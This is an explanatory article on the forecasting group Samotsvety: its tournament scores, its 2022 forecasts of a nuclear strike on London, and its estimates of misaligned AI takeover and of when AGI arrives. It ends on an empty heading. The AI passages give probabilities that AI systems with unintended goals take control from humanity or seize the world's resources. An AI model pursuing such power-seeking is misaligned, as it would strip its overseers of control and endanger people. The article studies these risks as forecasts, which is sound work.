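# Samotsvety Forecasting: its record and its forecasts of nuclear war, AI catastrophe and AGI

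## The team, its competition record and how it makes a forecast

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters who publish numerical probabilities for world events. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a three-person team in CSET-Foretell, an online forecasting competition that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2020 to inform US policy. They won its first two seasons. The group later grew, and from 2022 it published forecasts of nuclear war, AI systems taking control from humanity, and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term its forecasts define in more than one way. Some of these events have no precedent, and several of the forecasts run for decades, so people who rely on them do so because of the group's competition record. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its home page, wrote of the win that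 "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". How well the record supports these forecasts depends on what the competition measured and what kinds of question the team answered.

### Founders and members

Yagudin runs a research organisation, Arb Research. Sempere worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and now consults independently, and Lifland works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The group grew by adding people with strong records on three public forecasting sites, CSET-Foretell, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, though social connections also played some part. The German magazine *Spektrum* counted 15 members, according to an extract in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, and the current roster has 16, including a former public health doctor, a philosopher and a finance professional. Eight of the 16,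 but none of the three founders, list themselves as superforecasters, a title that the company Good Judgment gives to forecasters it picks for top accuracy.

The group does forecasting consulting. In October 2021, its founders wrote a report on prediction markets for Upstart, an AI lending company. In the newest post listed on Samotsvety's site, from October 2024, seven members estimated how likely each of various catastrophes was to kill more than a million people in a single year during the following decade. They also discussed what their estimates meant for Sentinel, a group that tries to prevent such catastrophes.

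### What the scores measure

Forecasting competitions usually grade people with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula as (1/N) Σ (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

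Hard questions raise everyone's Brier score, so CSET-Foretell ranked people by a relative score, which is their own Brier score minus the crowd's on the same questions. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance and it happened, the crowd scored 0.16. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scored 0.04, so their relative score was −0.12.

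The leaderboards add up these differences across questions rather than averaging them. CSET-Foretell was renamed INFER when it moved to the University of Maryland, and INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) calls the leaderboard figure "cumulative". So does the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the platform's last owner. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) also describes CSET-Foretell forecasters as competing on the sum. Samotsvety's 2021 total is 3 points below the crowd's, which would be impossible for an average because a Brier score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 2 on sites that count the error on both "yes" and "no".

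"Twice as good" therefore partly reflects how many questions a team answered. A team can double a rival's total by being twice as far ahead of the crowd on each question, or by answering twice as many questions. On a leaderboard in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, the first-placed forecaster had −0.93 from 21 questions, an average lead over the crowd of about 0.04, while the third-placed had −0.76 from a single question. Samotsvety does not say how many questions it or its rivals answered. Answering many questions is not enough to win, because bad forecasts also add to the total. RAND Forecasting Initiative lists the season scores of one forecaster who finished 2021 at +1.32, in 328th place out of 397.

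### The results

| Season | Samotsvety | Next-best team | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021, as reported in September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 |
| 2021, as reported now | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The 2020 season lasted about 13 months and ranked 152 individuals; the 2021 season lasted nine months and ranked 397. The team also beat the "professional forecasters", whom the platform paid a stipend because of their earlier accuracy.

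Samotsvety's own page has given two sets of figures for 2021, both of which put the team first by a wide margin. In September 2022 the team described itself as "a bit more than twice as good" as the runner-up, which matches scores of −2.43 and −1.039. Its current figures give a ratio of 3.7. The team doesn't explain the change. Late scoring may be one reason, since records from the RAND Forecasting Initiative show that a question about visas granted from September 2021 onwards ended only in December 2022. Late scoring would also fit the changes in other people's totals. Molly Hickman, a member who forecast under her own name, went from second place with −1.684 to fourth with −1.624. But the current page also lists four individual placings for a team it describes as three people, so a change in whom the platform counted as a team member could also have contributed.

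In a 2024 profile for Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews found that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to Samotsvety. The gap between them and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth.

Twelve of the 16 members also list their Brier scores on Good Judgment Open beside the median forecaster's. Their scores, which measure error, were 18 to 37% lower than the median. This comparison is more informative than the raw scores because each member answered different questions and sites do not all use the same scale.

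Samotsvety reports that it foresaw Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and bet on it at Insight Prediction, a small prediction market, where the winnings lifted it to fourth on the leaderboard. Samotsvety describes this as "one (1) large bet", so it counts as only a single question when judging the group's skill.

### How far the record can be trusted

The second win is the best evidence of the founders' skill. Their first good season might have been luck, but they repeated it against a field more than twice as large. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, reports that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, which supports recruiting on past success.

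It also means the later members' scores probably overstate their skill, because anyone chosen for a high score was probably somewhat lucky as well as good, and the luck will not last. Two versions of the team's page, one from September 2022 and a later one mostly from 2023, allow a small check. Of the twelve ratios to the Good Judgment Open median, ten stayed the same and two got slightly worse. The ratios are cumulative and change slowly, so this comparison could reveal only a large decline, and there was none.

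The team compiled most of this evidence itself and chose which placings to show. Outsiders can check the INFER results because the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has shut the platform down, keeps a public archive of every season's leaderboard. Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation, told Vox that he admired the team's "commitment to scoring their own accuracy", which he called rare among institutions.

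The kind of question involved is a more serious limit. Most of the questions behind the record resolved within 12 months, and the platform scored only 298 in all its seven seasons. The record also did not test very small probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen note that the software behind both INFER and Good Judgment Open accepted only whole percentages, so nobody could enter 0.02%, the sort of figure the team later published for a nuclear strike on London. Even if decimals had been allowed, the difference between two very small probabilities would hardly have changed a Brier score. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores almost zero, so a forecaster could be off by a factor of ten on rare events for years without dropping in the rankings.

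### Flawed incentives, by a founder's own account

Sempere and Lawsen's paper appeared in June 2021, a few months into the season that the team later won with its largest total. It lists ways that forecasting sites reward something other than accuracy, several of which apply to CSET-Foretell.

Because the site sums relative scores, forecasters do better by copying the crowd than by not forecasting. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the case where the site compares a forecaster's score with the average of everyone else's. Suppose two others say 20% and 60%, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the subject enters the midpoint, 40%. If the event happens, the others score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the newcomer scores 0.36. If it does not happen, the others average 0.20 and the newcomer scores 0.16. The newcomer beats the average by 0.04 either way.

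A more serious flaw concerns questions that can close early. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. The rule on CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open was not proper. It averaged a forecaster's score over the days a question stayed open, so that when an event happened early, the first few days made up the whole score. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a question with a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks, which otherwise runs for a year and resolves "no". An answer p during the first two weeks, followed by 0%, has an expected score of

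0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The first term is the penalty if the event happens. The second is the penalty if it doesn't, spread across 52 weeks. The sum is lowest, at 0.026, for a forecast of about 74%, while an honest forecast of 10% gives 0.081. In *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) also argue that this scoring system takes too little account of when people make their forecasts.

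Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know, since a rival can use it. Sempere and Lawsen write that public-spirited forecasters may respond by sharing "only among themselves". A team that meets privately does this legitimately, but some of its lead over the crowd may come from pooling information that most of the crowd had no chance to pool.

Yagudin is one of the paper's examples of score-chasing. On a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, he commented, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points". He added that a "no" could come only years later, when he would probably no longer care about his score. According to a footnote, one of the paper's authors is on a team with Yagudin but does not share his "amoral maximizing perspective to such an extent".

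It is not known how much of the winning margin came from such play. Every competitor faced the same rule, and nothing suggests that the founders exploited it systematically, though they understood it better than most. The individual scores on Good Judgment Open do not settle the question, because that site has the same flaw.

### From question to number

A Samotsvety forecast usually begins by splitting the question into steps. In October 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war, Samotsvety (2022) divided the risk to London into three steps: Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine, and a nuclear weapon hits London. Forecasters estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all three happen, about 0.02%.

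For each part, a forecaster looks for a base rate, or how often similar events have happened, and adjusts it for whatever is different this time. This went wrong when one member gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court would overturn a ruling by North Carolina's highest court in *Moore v. Harper*. The justices upheld the ruling, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.66. In a post-mortem, the member blamed the choice of base rate, the adjustment to it and cognitive bias. In the nuclear round, one forecaster admitted that the "proven technique" of building base rates was less applicable, and instead used a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that a forecast shouldn't go below 5% if the decision depends on one person.

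Members discuss a question, and then each participant gives a separate number. In a profile excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, Matthews describes regular conversation on Slack and a Saturday meeting that he calls the heart of the group. Seven people gave forecasts in October 2022, and only two of them, Yagudin and Sempere, had been in the trio that won the competition.

The team's forecasters put the probability of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a month at 27, 4, 2, 0.1, 9, 8 and 7%. To combine these, the team dropped the highest and the lowest, leaving 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9%. It converted each remaining probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0204, 0.0417, 0.0753, 0.0870 and 0.0989. The geometric mean of these odds (the fifth root of their product) is 0.0560, which converts back to a probability of 0.0560/1.0560, or 5.3%.

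The result depends on how the answers are combined. A plain average of all seven gives 8.2%, because the single 27% pulls it up. The median is 7%. The geometric mean of odds without trimming gives 4.0%, because this kind of mean responds to ratios and 0.1% is many times smaller than the rest. The team trims answers to limit the effect of such outliers, but a dropped answer still affects the result because it determines which others are kept. If the forecaster who answered 0.1% had not taken part, the team would have dropped the 2% answer as the lowest, and the result would have been 6.7%. When Samotsvety corrected an error in its aggregation a day after publishing, it acknowledged that with so few forecasters the estimates were "fairly sensitive" to each one.

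## The 2022 nuclear war forecasts and a nuclear expert's objections

Samotsvety first forecast the nuclear risk to London in March 2022, about two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Eight forecasters, five from the group and three outsiders with good records, estimated the chance of dying there in a nuclear explosion within a month. They wanted to help people decide whether to leave big cities. They chose London because it seemed a likely target and is a centre of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Samotsvety (2022) put the risk at 24 micromorts, a 24 in a million chance of death, and advised against leaving.

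### A month's risk in London

If no nuclear weapon hit London, the answer to the question would be zero. If one did, the answer would be the share of Londoners it killed, reduced to allow for reasonable people who had left because of warning signs. The forecasters saw a 0.067% chance that NATO and Russia would fight a nuclear exchange that killed at least one person within the month. Given an exchange, they saw an 18% chance that a weapon would hit London. They gave an informed person a 25% chance of failing to get out first, and anyone still there a 78% chance of dying. The result is

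0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%,

or about 24 micromorts. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about 10 hours, and Samotsvety judged that moving away would cost more in lost work and inconvenience. *WIRED*'s *Worried About Nuclear War?* compares the risk with riding a motorcycle for 144 miles.

The individual answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, a more than millionfold difference. Pooling all the answers gives 3.1 micromorts. The published figure, which excludes the most extreme answers, is nearly eight times as high.

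The 24 micromorts were also a best guess rather than an average over the values the risk might have. In the comments on Samotsvety's post, Lifland at first gave a 25% chance that the figure was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. A reader calculated that the average would then be 7.75 times the published number. Lifland lowered the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%, but he thought these should still roughly double the estimate.

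Yagudin had persuaded him with an argument about base rates. A commenter had objected that the team's risk for a month of crisis looked like the risk for an ordinary month. Yagudin answered that a base rate already averages calm months with crises. He thought a reasonable forecaster would have given a serious worsening in Ukraine a chance of more than 10%. If such a crisis raised the risk to 100 times the base rate, it alone would push the average above ten times the base rate, which is impossible because the base rate is the average. So the crisis could raise the risk about tenfold at most. The argument works only if the base rate is roughly right.

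### Scoblic's case

J. Peter Scoblic, who studies nuclear strategy at the think tank New America and once worked on Senate approval of the New START arms treaty, doubted that anyone could know the base rate. Nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed state, so there is no frequency to start from. He quoted another nuclear expert, James Acton, who believes in probabilistic forecasting but said of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude".

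Scoblic nevertheless gave numbers, somewhat reluctantly, to show where he and the team disagreed. He started with conventional war between NATO and Russia, which he thought would almost certainly come before a nuclear one. There is at least some history to base an estimate on, since the two sides have often come close to direct combat and mostly avoided it. He gave a 5% chance of a conventional war within a year and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear.

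Scoblic objected most strongly to the 18% for London, which implies an 82% chance that London escapes even after NATO and Russia have fired nuclear weapons at each other. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War, with almost no data, about whether anyone could control such a war. Both sides would want to stop, but each would also have a reason to fire first, because it would fear losing its weapons before it could launch them. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said after a 2018 exercise that it "ends bad", meaning in global nuclear war. Scoblic thought even odds would be reasonable and settled on 65%.

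The team had argued that Russia was unlikely to target huge numbers of civilians. Scoblic replied that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", many of which are in capitals. He also expected many Londoners to try to leave at once if nuclear war broke out in Europe, so he put the chance of failing to escape at 70%.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
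| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed person fails to escape | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | about 15 |

Scoblic also wrote that measuring nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours "trivializes the apocalypse" by equating it with a short daily nap. Officials might ignore such a bloodless forecast, or read a 0.067% risk as permission to neglect the danger. This is an objection to how people might use the number, not to its accuracy. Scoblic acknowledged that the team was not writing for officials and that such estimates can guide personal decisions.

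### How much of the gap the reply closes

Yagudin and Sempere replied that two corrections together "bridge the order of magnitude" between the forecasts. One was that they had meant prepared readers who would leave at early warning signs, while Scoblic had imagined people trying to escape after a nuclear war had begun. Scoblic agreed that early leavers would have a much better chance, but he questioned how many would leave and stay away for months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Ukraine Post #8*, found 25% a fair estimate of the chance of failing to escape for someone who leaves when conventional war starts, and 70% fair for someone who waits for the first nuclear weapon. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), called the difference over escape a "fake disagreement".

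That seems right, and using the team's 25% lowers Scoblic's estimate from 370 micromorts to about 132. This is a little above the highest answer from the team's forecasters, 112.5, although Yagudin and Sempere said the adjustment put him within their range.

The other correction was to the base rate. Luisa Rodríguez, writing for Rethink Priorities (2019), had put the chance of a US–Russian nuclear war at 0.38% a year, the plain average of three estimates: 0.9% from a study of near-misses, 0.24% from a survey of security experts, and 0.01% derived from superforecasters' answers. Yagudin and Sempere preferred the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.13%. Their arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the smallest estimate, without which the same method gives 0.46%. The estimates also measure different things, since the 0.9% covers only accidental war.

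The larger problem is that Scoblic's result does not use this base rate. He had said he would raise Rodríguez's 0.38% to 0.65% because the US and Russia had abandoned most of their arms control agreements, but that figure described the risk without a war in Ukraine. His table instead puts the risk of an exchange at 5% × 25% = 1.25% a year, or 0.10% a month. He based the 25% on an informal poll of nuclear experts and his own judgment. Scoblic accepted the point about averaging and said it would lower his estimate "a bit", but admitted that he had not studied Rodríguez's figures in detail. Yagudin and Sempere claimed that the correction could change the estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 3, although the two sides' figures for an exchange differed by a factor of only 1.6. If Scoblic had adopted the team's figures for both an exchange and escape, his estimate would still have been 3.6 times theirs.

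The remaining gap comes entirely from escalation. Yagudin and Sempere argued that not knowing the answer is no reason to say 50%. If a nuclear exchange could end in four ways (a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or escalation to cities such as London), someone who knew nothing more would give each a 25% chance. They went below 25% because a strike on London would probably lead to one on Moscow, which both sides would want to avoid. Scoblic agreed that a hard question need not have even odds, but pointed out that the 25% depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who counted containment on one battlefield, in one region and in the whole of Ukraine as separate outcomes would get a much lower figure for London.

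Mowshowitz reasoned differently and reached an estimate closer to the team's. He gave a 13% chance that the West would respond to Russia's first use of a nuclear weapon in a way that led to all-out war, and a 10% chance that Putin would start an all-out war anyway, for a total of 23%. This figure also rests on judgment alone, so it does not resolve the disagreement. He had also read both forecasts before making his own, and was "somewhat suspicious" that his final estimate, about 100 micromorts for the month, fell between them.

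The two sides never agreed on whether a base rate exists. Yagudin and Sempere suggested Laplace's law of succession, which says that if an event has not happened in n years, its chance of happening in the next year is 1/(n + 2). In his own model, Sempere counted from 1953 and got 1/71, or 1.4% a year and 0.12% a month. He halved this to 0.06% a month because the rule "tends to overestimate", which brought it close to the group's 0.067%. The halving was a judgment call. Scoblic said that there was too little history to validate any such model, and asked whether anyone had tested these methods on other rare events.

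Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary from October 2022, goes further and rejects numerical forecasts of nuclear war altogether. It argues that superforecasting teams need a good base rate, and that without one nobody can judge between subjective estimates. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at one in a hundred. Scoblic, by contrast, thought that numbers could help identify the most likely routes to catastrophe, and hoped that combining forecasters with subject experts would improve the forecasts.

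Yagudin and Sempere had also asked for an expert's reasons for optimism and suggested the renewal of New START as one. Scoblic called the extension "the bare minimum". The treaty expired without a replacement on 5 February 2026, as Common Dreams reports.

### October 2022

By early October, Ukraine was retaking territory and Russia had claimed to annex four of its regions. Seven forecasters, four of whom had taken part in March, put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. They gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the month after a first use. If it did spread, they gave a 14% chance that a weapon would hit London within another month. Multiplying these two figures by the 5.3% gives about a 0.02% chance that London would be hit. Samotsvety again expected that leaving would be worse for most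 readers than staying, but advised them to go if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon.

The same people also directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October, and their pooled answer was 0.066%, more than three times the multiplied figure. The two figures need not match exactly, because the multiplied steps allow up to three months for the escalation, while the direct question covered only October but included every route to a strike, such as a false alarm. Sempere trusted the multiplied figure more and considered a threefold difference normal for events this unlikely.

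In the comments on Samotsvety's post, a reader showed that four of the seven forecasters had given direct answers at least eight times the product of the probabilities they gave for the individual steps. Two of those four had also given answers implying that, if nuclear conflict spread beyond Ukraine within a year, there was less than a 10% chance that it would do so in the first month. The reader concluded that the pooling was mainly filtering out careless answers. One team member replied that they should have checked for this beforehand, and another attributed some of the problems to working quickly. The aggregation error was also discovered through the comments, when someone could not reproduce a pooled figure because Sempere had left out the last forecaster's estimate.

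Sempere also worried that the team had been too confident in March, because its estimate of the monthly risk of a strike on London had since risen from 0.012% to about 0.02%, and the rise had looked larger before the correction. Forecasters should already allow for news that may arrive later, so large revisions can be a sign that the earlier forecast was too confident. Sempere took the change as a reason to move forecasts closer to 50%. Other members answered that the March forecast had covered only one month, and that events might have taken one of the worst 10 to 20% of paths. The corrected figures give Sempere's worry little support, because even a perfectly calibrated probability can rise by a factor of 1.6 as often as 60% of the time before its question resolves.

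On 19 October the team called its estimates "a bit dated" and said that other forecasters it had since polled gave lower ones. In his Forecasting Newsletter (2022) for that month, Sempere wrote that the probability "seems much lower". Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within the month or the year.

This outcome is very weak evidence about whether 16% was a good forecast. Someone who had said 2% would have given no nuclear use a 98% chance, and the team gave it 84%. A person who had trusted the two forecasts equally should afterwards favour the lower one by only 54 to 46. The outcome did not test the later steps, about spread beyond Ukraine and a strike on London, because they applied only if Russia used a nuclear weapon first.

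### Misreported figures

Several people misquoted these forecasts, usually by dropping a condition or changing a time frame. In its October post, Samotsvety wrote that Scoblic gave a 5% chance of a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange in the next month, implying about a 3.2% chance of a strike on London. His 5% was for a conventional war within a year. He put a nuclear exchange within a month at 0.10%, about one-fiftieth of the figure in the post.

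Scoblic made a smaller error in the other direction. In a CNN article of June 2022, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) wrote that a group of "highly regarded forecasters" gave a 0.8% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon against London before February 2023. They linked to Samotsvety's March forecast, in which 0.8% is the yearly chance of any NATO–Russia nuclear exchange that kills at least one person. The yearly figure for London would be 0.8% × 18%, or about 0.14%. Samotsvety corrects the mistake in a footnote to its list of media mentions. Scoblic had described the 0.8% correctly in his review three months earlier. By coincidence, the probabilities he multiplies in that review (5% × 25% × 65%) also give 0.8% a year for a strike on London.

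Alexander reported the 24 micromorts as a weekly risk, which overstates the risk by a factor of about four. The *Epoch Times* cited the team's 16% in an article headlined "One in Six Chance of Worldwide Nuclear War", according to a fuller version of Samotsvety's media list. The 16% was the team's probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. The team gave a probability of 1.6% for nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine.

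## The forecasts of AI takeover and of when AGI will arrive

In September 2022, Samotsvety published a pooled forecast by eleven members that gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humanity. The same members gave a 32% chance that someone would develop AGI within 20 years. Four months later, eight forecasters, most of them from the first group, used a different definition of AGI and gave it about even odds of arriving by 2041.

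### The September 2022 survey

Lifland ran the survey after mentioning the team in a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He had expected "tons of skepticism" about AI risk from his colleagues, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. A reader, Peter Wildeford, asked for the team's numbers on AI takeover and timelines, which led to two of the survey's five questions. The other three came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

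To prepare, the team spent a few weekly meetings discussing Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* section by section. Most of the forecasters had read it, though some who were short of time may have only skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, had researched how to make AI systems robust against adversarial inputs as an undergraduate, and later worked on using AI to improve open-ended reasoning.

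| Question | Condition | Pooled answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | No catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | No catastrophe before transformative AI | 81% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | None | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | None | 73% | 45–80% |

APS-AI is Carlsmith's term for AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and is strategically aware. Transformative AI changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This survey used the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI, which is roughly AI that transforms the world as profoundly, "in economic terms or otherwise", as cheap AI that could fully replace human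 labour would.

The forecasters' answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%; in odds, the highest was about 350 times the lowest. The team pooled the answers using a trimmed geometric mean of odds, which excluded both of these extremes, and used the same method again in its October nuclear forecast. Members without earlier involvement in effective altruism gave lower figures for both takeover and existential catastrophe.

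The team published only the final numbers from its AI survey, so nobody outside it can tell why one forecaster answered 3% and another 91.5%. Lifland wrote that the forecasters had no time to supply their reasons, and referred readers to his book review, which explains his own estimates of 35% for takeover and 80% for transformative AI by 2100. For the nuclear forecast, the team had published its steps, so Scoblic could challenge a particular one, the 18% for London.

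### Why the five figures do not combine

The 38% chance of catastrophe assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and the question sets no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying it by the 73% chance of AGI by 2100 therefore doesn't give the existential risk from AI this century. The team gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but it should lie between the 32% for AGI within 20 years and the 73% for AGI by 2100. The chance of AGI by 2070 followed by an existential catastrophe from AI would then be between about 12% and 28%.

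The 38% estimate is higher than the 25% estimate for takeover partly because it is conditional on AGI arriving, while the takeover estimate includes the chance that AI never becomes powerful enough this century. The 38% also covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, which might include a permanent dictatorship that people maintained with AI, even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended. Lifland gave most weight to misaligned takeover but considered the other possibilities "non-negligible".

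Whether a forecast is conditional on no earlier catastrophe also matters. The survey defines transformative AI and AGI similarly, but the pooled chance by 2100 is 81% for transformative AI with that condition and 73% for AGI without it. The difference was large for at least one forecaster, who gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance but must have given AGI 80% or less, because nobody gave a higher answer for AGI. If this forecaster treated the two terms as equivalent, the answers imply about a 20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI this century.

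Even when the conditions match, the product of the pooled answers does not exactly equal the pooled overall risk. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance if AGI arrives, while another answers 90% to both questions. Their overall risks of catastrophe are 5% and 81%, which the geometric mean of odds pools to 32%. Pooling each question separately gives 75% for AGI and 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrives, and the product is 37.5%. Dropping the extreme answers complicates this further, because the team may drop different people's answers on different questions.

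### The January 2023 timelines

Epoch, a research group preparing a review of forecasts of transformative AI, asked the team to update its timelines. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023, and *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) lists eight anonymous sets of answers.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
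| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |

Six of the eight forecasters chose a year between 2034 and 2039, but the other two chose 2050 and 2060, which raises the mean to 2041. The median is 2038, halfway between the fourth- and fifth-earliest answers, 2037 and 2039.

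Samotsvety also printed a "95% CI" of 2024 to 2059 beside the mean. This range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the eight answers, so it shows how much the forecasters' answers differed. It does not mean that AGI has a 95% chance of arriving between those years. For the year by which AGI would have a 90% chance of having arrived, the same formula produces a range that starts in 2008.

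The forecasters were much less certain about AGI itself. On average, they gave it a 10% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2164. The 2164 average excludes two forecasters who never reached 90% because they thought some other catastrophe might permanently prevent AGI. The team also thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan, but called this "highly uncertain".

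David Atkinson, who was adding the forecast to Epoch's review, combined the answers differently, by fitting a curve to each forecaster's probabilities over time and then pooling the curves. He reported in a comment on the post by Yagudin and colleagues that the pooled curve reaches 50% in 2043, close to the team's mean. It gives an 89% chance by 2100, compared with the team's 81%. His figure for 2100 is probably higher because each fitted curve eventually approaches 100%, while two of the forecasters believed that AGI might never come.

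### How much the team changed its mind

In 2022 the forecasters' pooled estimate was a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Linear interpolation between their new mean answers for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% for 2042. The same calculation gives 36% for F9, who gave the lowest probability of the eight for 2050, and this is still above the 2022 pooled estimate.

The change in pooling method accounts for almost none of the increase. The published 2023 figures are plain averages, but pooling the same answers by the 2022 method gives almost the same results, 30% for 2030 and 64% for 2050. A change in who took part may have contributed more. The 2023 post credits eight of the 11 people from the earlier survey, along with two newcomers, for joining the discussion or submitting forecasts. One participant who gave AGI within 20 years only a 10% chance in 2022 either dropped out or became much more confident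 within four months.

The team also changed its definition of AGI from economic transformation to a strict Turing test adapted from a Metaculus question. Judges try to identify an AI among a group of people, who try to show that they are human. The AI has to compete with someone who knows more than 95% of the population and has access to experts. It passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the people. With ten judges and six people, at least five judges would have to rank the AI above at least two of the people. A judge who ranked everyone at random would do so about 71% of the time, so an AI could pass while still being somewhat recognisable.

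AI could meet either definition first. Yagudin and colleagues warned that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. In that case, AI would transform the economy before it passed the Turing test, and switching to the test should have lowered the probabilities. But an AI that passed might be too expensive to replace workers, or regulation might keep it out of the economy. AI would then pass the test first, and some of the increase would be due to the new definition.

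A real change of mind is still the best explanation for most of the increase. The team compared the old and new figures directly and did not mention the definition when it explained the difference. It had spent more time on the subject and had considered whether its members had mostly encountered arguments for one side. Some forecasters still gave substantial weight to Laplace's law and other general priors, which use little information about AI itself, but the group had moved towards picturing progress year by year and estimating the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Members had also spent significant time using the newest AI systems and watching people build applications on them, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed without forecasts from the same date under both definitions.

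### Objections to the Turing test

A reader called aogara objected that the test was a poor proxy for what people care about. An AI might transform the economy or be able to take over the world while judges could still recognise it as an AI, and one that passed might pose no existential threat because it had no goals of its own or lacked the power to overcome humanity. The reader wanted separate forecasts for economic growth and existential risk, and also suggested forecasting the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of that in every earlier year. That would detect an AI that seized the world's resources for its own purposes, even if the human economy collapsed and GDP fell.

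Sempere replied that GDP was a bad measure because it misses much of the value people create, such as the value of Wikipedia. Yagudin said the team had told forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", to avoid odd edge cases. That answers the complaint about technicalities, but aogara's more basic objection was that people tend to treat AGI as a single thing, when different paths of AI development carry different risks, and skill at language, robotics and computer vision may arrive at different times.

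The forecast is also very hard to score if the definition is read in spirit. The post sets up no contest and names no judges, so two people could disagree in December 2026 about whether the same AI meets the standard. If nothing meets it yet, the forecasts have lost little credibility, because the eight forecasters on average gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2026.

Another reader asked whether the team was making any forecasts about the near future, which would be easier to check and could help people decide how far to trust its views on AI. Yagudin said he had recorded "a bunch of soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and had encouraged others in the group to do the same. He did not intend to publish his own expectations on the forum.

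### A million deaths within a year

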